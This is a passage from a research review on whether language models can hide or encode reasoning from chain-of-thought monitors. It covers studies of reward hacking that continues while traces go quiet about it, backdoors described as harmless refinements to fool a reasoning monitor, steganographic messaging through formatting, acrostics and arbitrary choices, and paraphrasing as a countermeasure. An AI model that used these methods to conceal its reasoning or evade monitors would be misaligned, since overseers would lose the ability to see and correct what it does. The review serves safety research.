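The causal result holds despite the objection. When certain words were penalised, the model replaced them but kept the same method, without being instructed to evade anything. If the forbidden words had described cheating, a developer searching for them would have seen them disappear and might have concluded that the cheating had stopped. The spread to unseen names also holds as a finding, since it doesn't depend on whether a person could decode the substitutes. Skaf and colleagues worry that a model trained to avoid something trivial, such as swearing, might learn a habit of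 rewording that later hides something serious, but they didn't test this.

### Training against a monitor that understands the text

A monitor that judges the meaning of a trace is much harder to satisfy with a synonym. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained models against such a monitor to address reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its task to score well without doing the work. When the monitor put strong pressure on the content of the traces, rather than their length, the models kept hacking but stopped discussing it in their traces.

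Under the distinctions used in this report, Baker and colleagues found omission, and the model may not have encoded its reasoning. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* points out that the hacks probably gained little from extra reasoning. A model can make a test pass by skipping it, without first writing out the plan. Schulz and colleagues also note that nobody showed the missing reasoning was still being computed in the trace.

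Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, saw the same pattern on maths problems. They kept only very hard questions and deliberately counted any negative number as correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model earned reward for its answers and for satisfying a monitor that read its trace. It learned to satisfy the monitor with a genuine-looking derivation, then give a negative number that didn't depend on it.

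Anwar and colleagues countered this by rewarding traces that help to predict the answer. They take all the traces the model sampled for a problem and compare

log *p*(answer | its own trace) − log (average of *p*(answer | each trace in the group))

If the model writes −1 regardless of its derivation, then −1 is about equally likely after every trace, and the difference is close to zero. An answer that follows from the derivation is much more likely after its own trace than after the others. Adding this term reduced the hacking and made the traces more transparent.

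The term measures how closely a trace is tied to the answer, not how readable it is. A private code that determined the answer would score as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues prove more generally that a trace must carry information about the output for monitoring to help, but that this isn't enough. The method addresses decorative traces but doesn't directly protect against encoded ones.

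Developers sometimes apply this kind of pressure by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that its reward function had access to about 8% of traces during the training of Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research warns that later models could inherit some of the effect if developers start training them on traces from these models. This is evidence that the three models were exposed to the pressure, but it doesn't establish that any of them learned to encode its reasoning.

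### Penalties on the answer alone

Penalising only the final answer may not avoid the problem, because the penalty can change the trace too. Researchers call this effect feedback spillover. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to keep a word out of its answers may also keep it out of the trace. The answer also follows from the trace, so training favours traces without objectionable content because they are more likely to lead to answers without it.

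The arithmetic of training makes the effect of clean-looking traces explicit. For each sample, the update is proportional to

(*R*_task + *R*_answer) · (∇ log *p*(trace) + ∇ log *p*(answer | trace))

Here *R*_answer is the penalty on the answer, and each ∇ term is the change to the weights that would make that piece of text more likely. Multiplying out gives a term *R*_answer · ∇ log *p*(trace). This term makes some traces more likely and others less likely, even though the penalty is computed only from the answer.

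In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a checking script. The answer was random, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it in the script. Training penalised final answers that mentioned the script. After training, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its traces mentioned reading the script less often. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B took the correct option from a hint in the question. Penalising answers that mentioned the hint made the model mention it much less in its trace, but the model kept using it.

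Both cases are again omission, since the model could read a script or copy a hint without first discussing it. In a test on factoring polynomials, a penalised intermediate expression also vanished from the trace. The researchers don't count that as hiding, because the model may have stopped using the expression.

The researchers tried having separate models write the trace and the answer, and also deleting from the update the term that caused the spillover. Together, these changes eliminated the spillover in the puzzle task with little loss of reward. In the hint task, they kept the hint visible but reduced the reward to nearly zero, so the combination isn't a general fix.

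None of this training rewarded short traces, but the same two mechanisms should apply to a penalty on long answers. Such a penalty might shorten the trace even if the developer leaves the trace unscored for safety, though the spillover experiments didn't test this.

### Rewarding text that doesn't look like maths

The most direct attempt to produce encoded reasoning failed. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes rewarding a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for solving maths problems with traces that did not look like maths or English. The prompt told the model that its reasoning could be weird and that no human would see it. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated each trace for illegibility from 0 to 1.

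The rewards combined this rating *i* with correctness *c*, which was 1 or 0. The table shows the value each reward would have for a correctly formatted response in three extreme cases: a fully legible trace with a right answer, pure gibberish with a wrong answer, and pure gibberish with a right answer.

| Run | Rater | Reward | Legible, right | Gibberish, wrong | Gibberish, right | What the model wrote |
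| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Weak | 0.5 + *i*(1 + *c*) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Gibberish, followed by ordinary working |
| B | Strong | 0.5 + *i*(1 + *c*) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Similar gibberish for every problem |
| C | Weak | As above, but 0 unless *i* > 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Unrelated words |
| D | Weak | (0.5 + *i*) · *c* | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Ordinary working, with the last line repeated |

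In every run, the reward was highest for gibberish that helped the model solve the problem, but the model never learned to write it. In run A, it fooled the weak rater by putting a long stretch of nonsense before legible reasoning. In runs B and C, it wrote nonsense that gave little or no help with the problem. This is unsurprising, since in run B gibberish with a wrong answer received three times the reward of a correct solution in plain language. In run D, where a wrong answer received no reward, the model kept its ordinary reasoning and raised its reward slightly by repeating itself.

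Run B's traces looked much like illegible reasoning but helped it little. Its accuracy stayed slightly above that of a model answering without a trace, and far below that of a model reasoning legibly. Its lead over answering without a trace was not growing, so longer training seemed unlikely to help much.

The failure is informative because the run was long. The longest training lasted about 4,000 steps of 1,024 traces each, or around four million traces, so a way of writing that turns up once in a million traces would have appeared about four times. The model also trained against the strong rater for ten times as long as it had taken to fool the weak one, without fooling it.

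The post's examples also bear on whether a code could emerge gradually. An English solution with most of its vowels dropped receives an illegibility rating of 0.41, compared with 0.33 for ordinary English prose about the same problem. Under run D's reward, dropping vowels would therefore have raised the score of a correct answer from 0.83 to 0.91. This incentive is small, and getting a few more answers wrong would cancel it. Scrambling the letters as well raised the rating to 0.66, but a small model may no longer have been able to follow its own text.

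The post advises taking the result "with a big grain of salt". The model is tiny by current standards, and one commenter guessed that it was between 10 and 1,000 times too small to develop a trace that was useful but illegible. The experimenter also didn't search thoroughly for the best training settings. This experiment didn't reward short traces either, and the strong rater gave the lowest score to any trace of fewer than five lines.

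### Hiding a plan from two monitors

Anthropic ran a more demanding test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model had to solve programming problems and also plant a backdoor that would secretly make the program give the wrong result for a particular input. Both tasks benefit from reasoning. One monitor read only the code, with its comments removed, and another also read the reasoning. Anthropic set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of honest solutions, then trained separate copies of the model to evade one or both monitors.

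The copy trained against the code monitor discussed its backdoors openly in its trace, and generally planted better ones when it had more reasoning tokens. The copy trained against the reasoning monitor wrote blatant backdoors and learned to describe them as refinements for unusual inputs, which convinced the monitor that read the description but not the one that saw only the code. The copy trained against both monitors gained nothing from its reasoning, because it could not use a longer trace to improve its backdoors without one of the monitors detecting them.

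Anthropic gave the model a lot of help. Before reinforcement learning, it trained Sonnet 3.7 on traces that another copy of the model had reworded to be subtle, leaving out any that a monitor caught. Skipping this step made no significant difference. Anthropic also gave partial rewards for working code and for a working backdoor, so the model didn't have to succeed at everything at once.

Anthropic suggests that models struggle to learn to encode their reasoning because disguising only part of it lowers their reward. A model that rewords half of its plan reasons less well and is still caught. Skaf and colleagues' coin model didn't have this problem, because each forbidden word it replaced reduced the penalty immediately. Using a code can also reduce performance, even when researchers teach it to the model. Anthropic cites work by Stickland and colleagues in which models that reasoned in a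 cipher succeeded on 37.6% of honest coding tasks, down from 66.6%.

The training included a reward related to length, but it encouraged the model to use its assigned thinking budget, which ranged from 512 to 16,384 tokens. The reward was meant to make the comparison between budgets meaningful, and put no general pressure on the model to write less. The experiment used several orders of magnitude less computing power than a commercial training run, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from it about training at commercial scale. Sonnet 3.7 is also an old model now.

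### Adding a length reward

The experiments suggest that a model makes whatever small change satisfies the penalty. If a program searches for certain words, the model replaces those words and keeps its method. If a monitor understands the text and the model doesn't need to reason about the forbidden subject, the model can leave the subject out or give a more acceptable explanation. The experiments that blocked these workarounds, using the strong rater and Anthropic's two monitors, didn't produce useful hidden reasoning.

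A length reward alone gives a model no initial incentive to move away from plain words, as arithmetic for the coin task shows. Suppose an open trace that names the coin's state six times and a coded trace each take 60 tokens and always lead to the right answer. The length reward subtracts 0.002 per token, the rate the SPAR researchers usually used. Without Skaf and colleagues' extra penalty on short responses, the average rewards would be as follows.

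| What the model does | Word penalty only | Length reward only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the states openly | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Replaces each name with a code word | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Guesses without a trace | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The substitutions that Skaf and colleagues found are poor evidence that length rewards lead models to encode their reasoning, because a reward based only on length is the same for a plainly worded trace and an encoded one of the same length.

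With both pressures, the code again earns the highest reward, but the model has to find it first. Until then, it can either name the states or guess, and the length reward now favours guessing. A model that first cut its open notes to 20 tokens would earn 0.60, slightly more than by guessing. If the model stops writing the states before it happens to find a substitute, it no longer has a trace in which a code could develop. Skaf and colleagues had to prevent this collapse, and a length reward would make it more likely.

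The result should depend on how much the model's accuracy relies on its trace. The coin task has only two possible answers, so guessing does fairly well. A product of two three-digit numbers has hundreds of thousands of possible values, and a guess would earn little more than the 0.1 for correct formatting. The model would therefore lose far more reward by dropping its working on the multiplication task, and combining a word penalty with a length reward could favour a compact substitute for that working. Repeating the multiplication task with a length reward in place of the penalty on short responses would be an easy way to test this.

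## Can a model compute inside text that looks innocent?

No model trained under a wording penalty learned to carry out a calculation in text about something else, which requires both disguise and computation. Schulz and colleagues tried to get models to do both at once. They compared this with steganographic messaging, which needs only the disguise, and encoded reasoning, which needs only the computation. For all three tasks, they tried prompting, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked examples.

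### A visible task and a hidden one

In each test, the model receives an ordinary request, such as a maths question, and an unrelated calculation with several steps. It answers the request, encodes each intermediate result of the calculation in how it writes the answer, and gives the final result on a separate last line. The researchers remove that line and show the rest to a monitor. Most of the encoding schemes use formatting or spacing, so they work with answers on any subject.

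For messaging, the prompt includes the running results and the model only has to hide them. For encoded reasoning, the model has no request to answer and writes its running results as a row of code words that don't look like normal text. Schulz and colleagues based the code words on the odd vocabulary in o3's traces.

The monitor, GPT-5-mini, scores each answer from 1 to 10 for suspicion, based on whether anything in it seems to be there for an unrelated reason. Schulz and colleagues count an answer as covert if it scores 3 or less. Ordinary answers averaged between 1.0 and 1.5, and answers with stray words added at the front averaged at least 9.8. The monitor isn't given the encoding scheme, though, and one that was could read the hidden values from the formatting.

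Encoding accuracy is the share of running results that a decoder can recover from the answer. A model could score well on this without reasoning in the text, by working out the results internally and then writing them down. Schulz and colleagues therefore also compared the accuracy of the final result with a no-trace baseline, the same model's accuracy when it has to answer immediately.

All of this took place in the model's visible answer, with its reasoning trace switched off. Models have had trouble controlling what they write in their traces, and the researchers didn't want to mistake that for an inability to reason inside innocent-looking text.

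### Why the hidden calculation matters

One of the hidden calculations is the coin puzzle, which a transformer can solve without a trace by counting the flips in parallel.

This shortcut doesn't work in the five-cup game. One move shifts every cup one place to the right and moves the last cup to the front. The other swaps the first two cups and also swaps the last two. If the ball starts in first place, a shift followed by a swap takes it to second place and back to first. A swap followed by a shift takes it to second place and then to third. Both sequences contain one move of each kind, so counting moves can't give the answer.

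Order also matters with three or four cups, but those shuffles break down into a fixed number of simpler counting problems that a transformer can solve in parallel. Five is the smallest number of cups for which no such breakdown exists.

A model can still save work by merging neighbouring moves. Ten moves become five double moves, then three, two and one. This takes four rounds, and a large transformer has dozens of layers. A thousand moves would take ten rounds. Because the number of rounds keeps growing with the length of the game, a network of fixed depth should eventually fail. But Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't settle whether a model can follow ten moves internally, so they also needed evidence from how the models behaved.

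### Text that helps without carrying anything

Innocent-looking text can help a model even when nothing is hidden in its wording, because every extra token gives it another forward pass. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small four-layer transformer to decide whether any three entries in a list sum to zero, digit by digit. On lists of 12 entries, a model that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, close to chance, while one that first wrote a row of dots was always right. The network can use each dot to add one pair of entries and check whether a third brings the sum to zero, then combine the results at the final token.

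These checks are independent, so the model can run them in parallel. Filler dots don't help with long sequences in the five-cup game, because they allow more parallel computation but not more consecutive steps. To get more consecutive steps, the model has to write tokens that record intermediate results.

Pfau and colleagues also found that it is hard to train a model to use filler. A model trained only on examples with dots in place of written steps did no better than a model without dots. The model did learn to use the dots when half the examples showed written steps that could be done in parallel. When the written steps depended on one another, as they do in most human reasoning, the model failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Commercial models of the time, including GPT-3.5, did no better with filler.

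Larger models now compute inside text that looks innocent. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) gave DeepSeek V3 short chains of equations and added dots or counting sequences before the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% without any special training, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, a later version, could write the filler itself when told not to reason in words, and counting then raised its accuracy by about 17 points.

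Brauer and colleagues showed that the models were using the filler. They copied DeepSeek V3's internal state at the filler positions from one problem into another. The first problem's answer then typically rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers, though the model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases. They also recovered intermediate values from the internal state with 82% to 94% accuracy. Someone with access to the model's internals could therefore have followed much of the calculation, even though the text showed only dots.

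These calculations were short and may have needed only a few more forward passes. Filler is therefore a separate concern from steganographic reasoning. It also complicates the evidence for steganographic reasoning, because a model that does better after writing a cover text may simply have benefited from the extra passes.

### Prompting

Schulz and colleagues gave eight leading models a scheme, two worked examples and a ten-step calculation. Several could pass messages covertly. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, hid values with 87% accuracy in text that scored 1.2 for suspicion. But when the models also had to calculate the values, almost none were both accurate and covert.

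The models usually encoded the first few values correctly but did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models computed those first values internally and then hid them, which is messaging. To get further, a model would have had to read back its hidden values and continue from them.

On the five-cup game, no model beat its no-trace baseline through steganographic reasoning, and only GPT-5.5 did so through encoded reasoning. Showing GPT-5.5 up to five worked examples improved its encoded reasoning but not its steganographic reasoning.

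Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a changing direction slightly more accurately when asked to hide its reasoning (about 75.5% correct, against 72.1%). Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability and noticed that the instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt did. Adding the same explanation to the baseline improved the results of six of the seven models. Two models still did better with one of the two hiding schemes, but a decoder recovered their hidden values no better than chance, so they can't have been using the scheme to do the calculation. The researchers suspect that trying to follow the scheme made the models work through the task one move at a time.

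*NEST* reports a similar result. Models failed all 83 attempts at maths and maze problems under a steganographic scheme, though Claude Opus 4.5 had some success with simple counting.

### Training

For reinforcement learning, Schulz and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, and a coin puzzle with five steps. The prompt described the scheme, so the model didn't have to invent one. For messaging and steganographic reasoning, the reward was

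*R* = 0.1 · *f* + *a* · (1.1 − 0.1 · *s*)

Here *a* is the encoding accuracy, *s* is the suspicion score, and *f* is 1 if the answer has the right format. A perfect encoding with a suspicion score of 6 earns 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. An unsuspicious answer whose hidden values are random guesses also earns 0.6, because half the guesses are right on average.

Encoded reasoning, which the researchers trained without a monitor, reached near-perfect accuracy almost at once, and messaging did so in about a hundred steps. Steganographic reasoning was still at 69% accuracy after 760 steps, or nearly 49,000 sampled answers, and by then its text no longer looked suspicious at all. A model that always got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70%. The actual model always got the first value right and was near chance from the third onward.

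The monitor doesn't explain why steganographic reasoning failed, because messaging faced the same penalty for looking suspicious. The choice of scheme doesn't seem to explain it either. When the model could design its own scheme for a ten-step puzzle, encoded reasoning reached 98% within 100 steps and messaging reached 99% within 140, while steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59%.

Supervised fine-tuning supplies correct examples, so the model doesn't have to discover the behaviour by chance. Steganographic reasoning sometimes appeared with this method. The table shows how many training steps each model took to reach 95% encoding accuracy. The running sum resets to zero each time it reaches three.

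| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, steganographic reasoning | Five cups, messaging | Five cups, steganographic reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
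| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

When models learned steganographic reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they needed to learn messaging. Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. Two of the five failures are weak evidence, because the researchers stopped Inkling and the five-cup run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after only about twice the messaging budget.

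Success could also come suddenly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B didn't get a single complete sequence right until step 4,300. It was still below 10% at about step 9,500, then passed 90% within roughly 900 more steps. Anyone who tested the model at step 9,000 would have concluded that it couldn't reason this way.

The relative ease of messaging is consistent with results from *StegoBench*, a separate benchmark of 18 hiding schemes, where supervised training worked when a scheme consisted of choices about individual tokens. Released models can pass messages too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when instructed to leak confidential figures in a test, hid them in acrostics and image metadata.

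### A task full of arbitrary choices

Schulz and colleagues found one kind of visible task that made steganographic reasoning much easier. The model had to choose items to pack without exceeding a weight limit, by listing random packings and picking the best. Because the packings are supposed to be random, no particular one looks suspicious, so each choice to include or omit an item can encode one bit.

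GPT-5.5 could do this from a prompt alone. It tracked a coin through 24 steps, encoded every state correctly, and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models in the test lost track, most of them within the first few steps.

Reinforcement learning also worked here. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 100% encoding accuracy on a nine-step puzzle within about twenty training steps. That run rewarded every hidden value, which no ordinary training would do, so the researchers tried again, rewarding only the final answer and still lowering the reward when the text looked suspicious. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then stayed near chance. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is about eleven times its size, reached 100% by step 30, and its hidden values also became accurate, although nothing rewarded them.

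Of these experiments, this one came closest to producing steganographic reasoning through ordinary outcome-based training. However, the prompt described the scheme, so the model only had to learn that using it led to right answers. The text also looked suspicious when training stopped at step 40. Its suspicion score had averaged 5.2 over the run and was falling, but it was still around 4, above the researchers' threshold for covert text.

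### Planting an error

A model can write an accurate hidden record without using it. To test for this, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in the record, kept the text up to that point, and let the model continue.

In the five-step coin puzzle from earlier, the true states are tails, tails, heads, tails and tails. Suppose the researchers change the second state to heads in the model's written record. A model that relies on that record will continue with tails, heads and heads, and get the answer wrong. A model that works out the states internally will still continue with heads, tails and tails.

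The two models that had learned the packing task through reinforcement learning followed the planted error in 84% and 71% of later values. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after its long supervised training on running sums, the effect depended on the error's position. An error in the first value carried into only 2.5% of later values, an error in the fourth value into 45%, and an error in the fifth value or later into 80% to 95%. The model could apparently recompute three or four steps internally and relied on its record after that. The unsuccessful models had also stopped encoding correctly after the first few values.

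Nemotron-3-Super, another successful model trained on the same sums, depended less on its record. Its later values followed the error in 28% of cases, returned to the true values in 43%, and matched neither in the rest. Schulz and colleagues say there is good but not conclusive evidence that successful models reason through their hidden text.

The researchers ran this test only on models they had trained. For GPT-5.5, the evidence is the gap between 92% and 46%, but the packing task let the model write 24 lines before answering, while the baseline allowed no text before the answer. Some of the gain could therefore be a filler effect rather than a result of the hidden record. Having GPT-5.5 write 24 ordinary packings before answering would measure the size of that effect.

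### How much one pass has to do

Models learned to hide given values and to calculate in code, but had great difficulty doing both together. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the combination requires more computation than a single forward pass can do. The table lists what the model has to do when it records a value.

| Behaviour | Read the previous value | Work out the next one | Put it into code | Write sensible text on another subject |
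| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messaging | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steganographic reasoning, packing task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly any |

The packing task fits this explanation because a random choice requires no reasoning, so the model can use the forward pass for the calculation. Long supervised training might succeed by building internal mechanisms that do everything at once. The researchers didn't design their experiments to test this, and they offer it only as a hypothesis.

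If they are right, steganographic reasoning should be easier for models that can do more in each pass, and the amount models can do in a pass has grown quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that the longest tasks Astra can complete without a reasoning trace, at a 50% success rate, take humans between 8 minutes and an hour. The same team had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

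OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra can't use ordinary text to hide reasoning it needs. This is compatible with GPT-5.5's success at packing, because OpenAI was describing Astra's trace, while Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-5.5's visible answer. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI's conclusion holds on a task with as many arbitrary choices as the one Schulz and colleagues used, and after training a model to hide its reasoning this way.

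Schulz and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what models can learn, because they asked for the behaviour openly, used simple calculations and gave dense feedback. The bound could be too low, because easier schemes may exist that nobody has tried and because the researchers could afford to train only models below the frontier. They tested leading models only by prompting, the weakest of the three methods. Model size or ability clearly mattered in two cases, GPT-5.5 on prompted packing and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the outcome-only reward, and the stronger model did better in both.

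### Control over the trace

To reason steganographically in its trace, a model must also be able to control how the trace looks. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this ability in 13 reasoning models by pairing test questions with instructions about the trace, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid certain words. The models complied in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Some wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

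Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced control, and one small model's score fell by more than a factor of ten over its training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

Six months later, Astra surpassed these results. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Its control also increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the traces. It also found that Astra's control increased along with its ability to answer without a trace.

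Controlling what goes into a reasoning trace isn't the same as hiding reasoning in it. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A model can recall a name without written steps, so the text about the desk probably had nothing to do with the answer, even though this looks a lot like steganographic reasoning.

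### What changes when traces get shorter

None of these experiments rewarded short text, so we can only infer what they imply about compression. The most worrying result seems to be how quickly models learned encoded reasoning, since it doesn't need to be disguised and a length reward gives no incentive to disguise it. But the models had a lot of help. They were given a code in the prompt or asked to design one, and training rewarded each correctly coded value. Training also used no KL penalty, which would have discouraged strings of odd words.

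A length reward doesn't give a model a code or a reason to prefer one. The code words in the experiment were no shorter than what they stood for, like the substitute letters that Skaf and colleagues observed, so a model rewarded only for saving tokens would have written the digits. But the new results suggest that if some other pressure made a code useful, a model could probably learn to use it quickly.

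Compression may also make traces easier for a model to control. OpenAI compares models at matched lengths because a longer trace gives a model more chances to break an instruction. A model that learns to solve the same problem in a quarter of the tokens might therefore more easily keep the whole trace within a constraint, including one that helps it evade a monitor. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra about a monitor was enough to make it shorten its trace disproportionately, and it sometimes evaded the monitor as a result.

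The packing task suggests that a length reward would heavily penalize the cover text that steganographic reasoning needs. Each hidden bit took a whole line of items, prices and weights, so a model that wrote those lines only as cover would lose far more reward than one that wrote the bits openly. Even the formatting schemes need a word, a space or a sentence for each value, so a trace of a few dozen words has little room for a long calculation.

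That protection doesn't cover text the task requires anyway. Schulz and colleagues point out that the records of AI agents' work are full of arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program. The program needs those names however strongly training favours brevity, and choosing one name over another of the same length doesn't make the text longer.

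## How much hidden information does paraphrasing remove?

Developers can disrupt a code in a reasoning trace without deciphering it, by having a trusted model paraphrase the text. If they paraphrase every trace, a code helps the model only if it survives the paraphrasing. Researchers can also use paraphrasing as a test. If a model is less accurate with paraphrased traces than with the originals, this suggests that the original wording carried information the model needed.

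Paraphrasing a trace after the model has finished writing it can stop a hidden message from reaching another reader, but by then the model has already used any information hidden in its original wording. To interrupt encoded or steganographic reasoning, the paraphraser has to replace each part of the trace before the model writes the next.

### Rewording as a test

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test to find out whether pressures such as an implicit length penalty had led models to store information in their phrasing. A language model reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. Each time, a chat model with 175 billion parameters continued from the reworded opening and answered the question. They withheld the question from the paraphraser so that it would be less likely to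 add helpful reasoning of its own. Rewording the whole trace would have shown little, because the last sentences almost always state the answer.

Accuracy with paraphrased traces closely matched accuracy with the original traces on almost all of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions. However, this is weak evidence about today's reasoning models. The traces averaged only four sentences, and they improved accuracy substantially on just one set, algebra word problems, where it rose from 28% without a trace to 43% with one. On the other seven sets, the trace changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so any hidden information in it could have had little effect.

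In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger describes a larger test on a reasoning model. He took 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. He then trained two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet learned to reason through reinforcement learning. He trained one to imitate the original traces and the other to imitate the reworded ones. If the original wording had carried part of the reasoning, the second copy should have done worse. The two copies were almost equally accurate on 1,500 competition maths problems.

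Rewording a trace while the model is still writing it might lower accuracy by distracting the model rather than by removing hidden information. In a preliminary experiment, Roger only asked the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no rewording, and its accuracy fell by 7%. Training new copies avoids this problem.

This design can still miss a code if the rewording is reversible. Suppose a model writes a numbered list whenever an equation should come next, and bullet points otherwise. If the paraphraser always swaps the two list styles, the new copy can learn the reversed rule. To prevent this, Roger told the paraphraser to follow standard formatting rules and sampled its output with some randomness.

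In the comments on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger said he thought the rewording had broken at least a fifth of the links between a trace's form and what came next. If accuracy falls in proportion to the links broken, all of them together could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points. Having a trace at all raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The estimate is loose because the fraction is a guess, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1 point, and the calculation multiplies any measurement error by five. Roger said a 5-point gap in a future model would make him very concerned. By the same arithmetic, hidden information could then account for 25 points.

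All of the traces came from a model with a generous thinking budget. When a commenter asked about length penalties, Roger replied that the results mostly ruled out one specific view, that even mild length control would produce a lot of hidden reasoning because English is so inefficient. He agreed that the experiment was worth repeating on traces generated with smaller budgets. Repeating it on traces shortened by a strong length reward would test the effect of compression much more directly.

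In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) removed the final-answer line from open models' step-by-step solutions and asked each model to answer from what remained. Accuracy with reworded solutions stayed within about 1% of accuracy with the originals. Removing the reasoning entirely lowered accuracy by 20 to 33 points on hard science questions and by 28 to 43 on maths. The models evidently didn't need the exact wording, but the last step of a solution may still have contained the result. Lanham and colleagues had avoided this problem by rewording only the opening.

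None of these tests can detect computation that doesn't depend on wording. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, which suggests that the extra forward passes alone didn't help the models they tested. Brauer and colleagues cite later work by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. A paraphraser could replace every one of those tokens with another word without reducing the number of forward passes available to the model.

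### Measuring what gets through

To evaluate paraphrasing as a filter, Roger and Greenblatt didn't wait for a model to invent a code. They built the strongest hiding schemes they could, using programs that were free to call language models as often as they liked, and measured how much information survived rewording. If models can't hide information better than these programs do, the result is an upper limit on what a model could get past the paraphraser. The procedure had four steps:

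1. An encoder answers a request while hiding a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A weaker, trusted model rewords the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the scheme tries to recover the bits from the reworded answer.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after rewording.

GPT-4 wrote the answers for most schemes, and GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded them. The paraphraser has to be the weaker model because a model that could read the hidden message might also preserve it. The quality scores matter because a paraphraser could remove every hidden bit by ruining the answer. The encoder also has to preserve answer quality, since training would select against a scheme that made answers noticeably worse.

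Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered a message perfectly. If each message has *n* bits and the decoder gets a share *f* of them exactly right, the capacity in bits per answer is

*C* = *n* − *f* · log₂(1 / *f*) − (1 − *f*) · log₂((2^*n* − 1) / (1 − *f*))

The two subtracted terms measure how uncertain the receiver remains about the original message after decoding. With probability *f*, the decoded message is right. Otherwise, the formula treats each of the other 2^*n* − 1 possible messages as equally likely. For a 6-bit message that the decoder recovers half the time,

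*C* = 6 − 0.5 · log₂ 2 − 0.5 · log₂(63 / 0.5) = 6 − 0.5 − 3.49 ≈ 2.0

If the decoder recovers half of the six-bit messages, the capacity is about two bits per message rather than three, because nothing shows which messages arrived intact. If the decoder is right only once in 64 attempts, as it would be by guessing, the capacity is zero. The formula underestimates the capacity of schemes whose failed messages are still partly correct. Roger and Greenblatt reached similar conclusions with two other ways of estimating capacity.

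Roger and Greenblatt tested 256 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 maths questions from AQUA-RAT. Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, the schemes almost always conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, and only those that damaged the answers most conveyed more than 1 bit. GPT-3.5-Turbo's maths answers averaged about 750 characters, so 2 bits per answer is roughly the 3 bits per kilobyte that they give as their main result. They say this figure depends on the paraphraser seeing the question and keeping only what is relevant to it, and on developers penalising answers that look abnormal.

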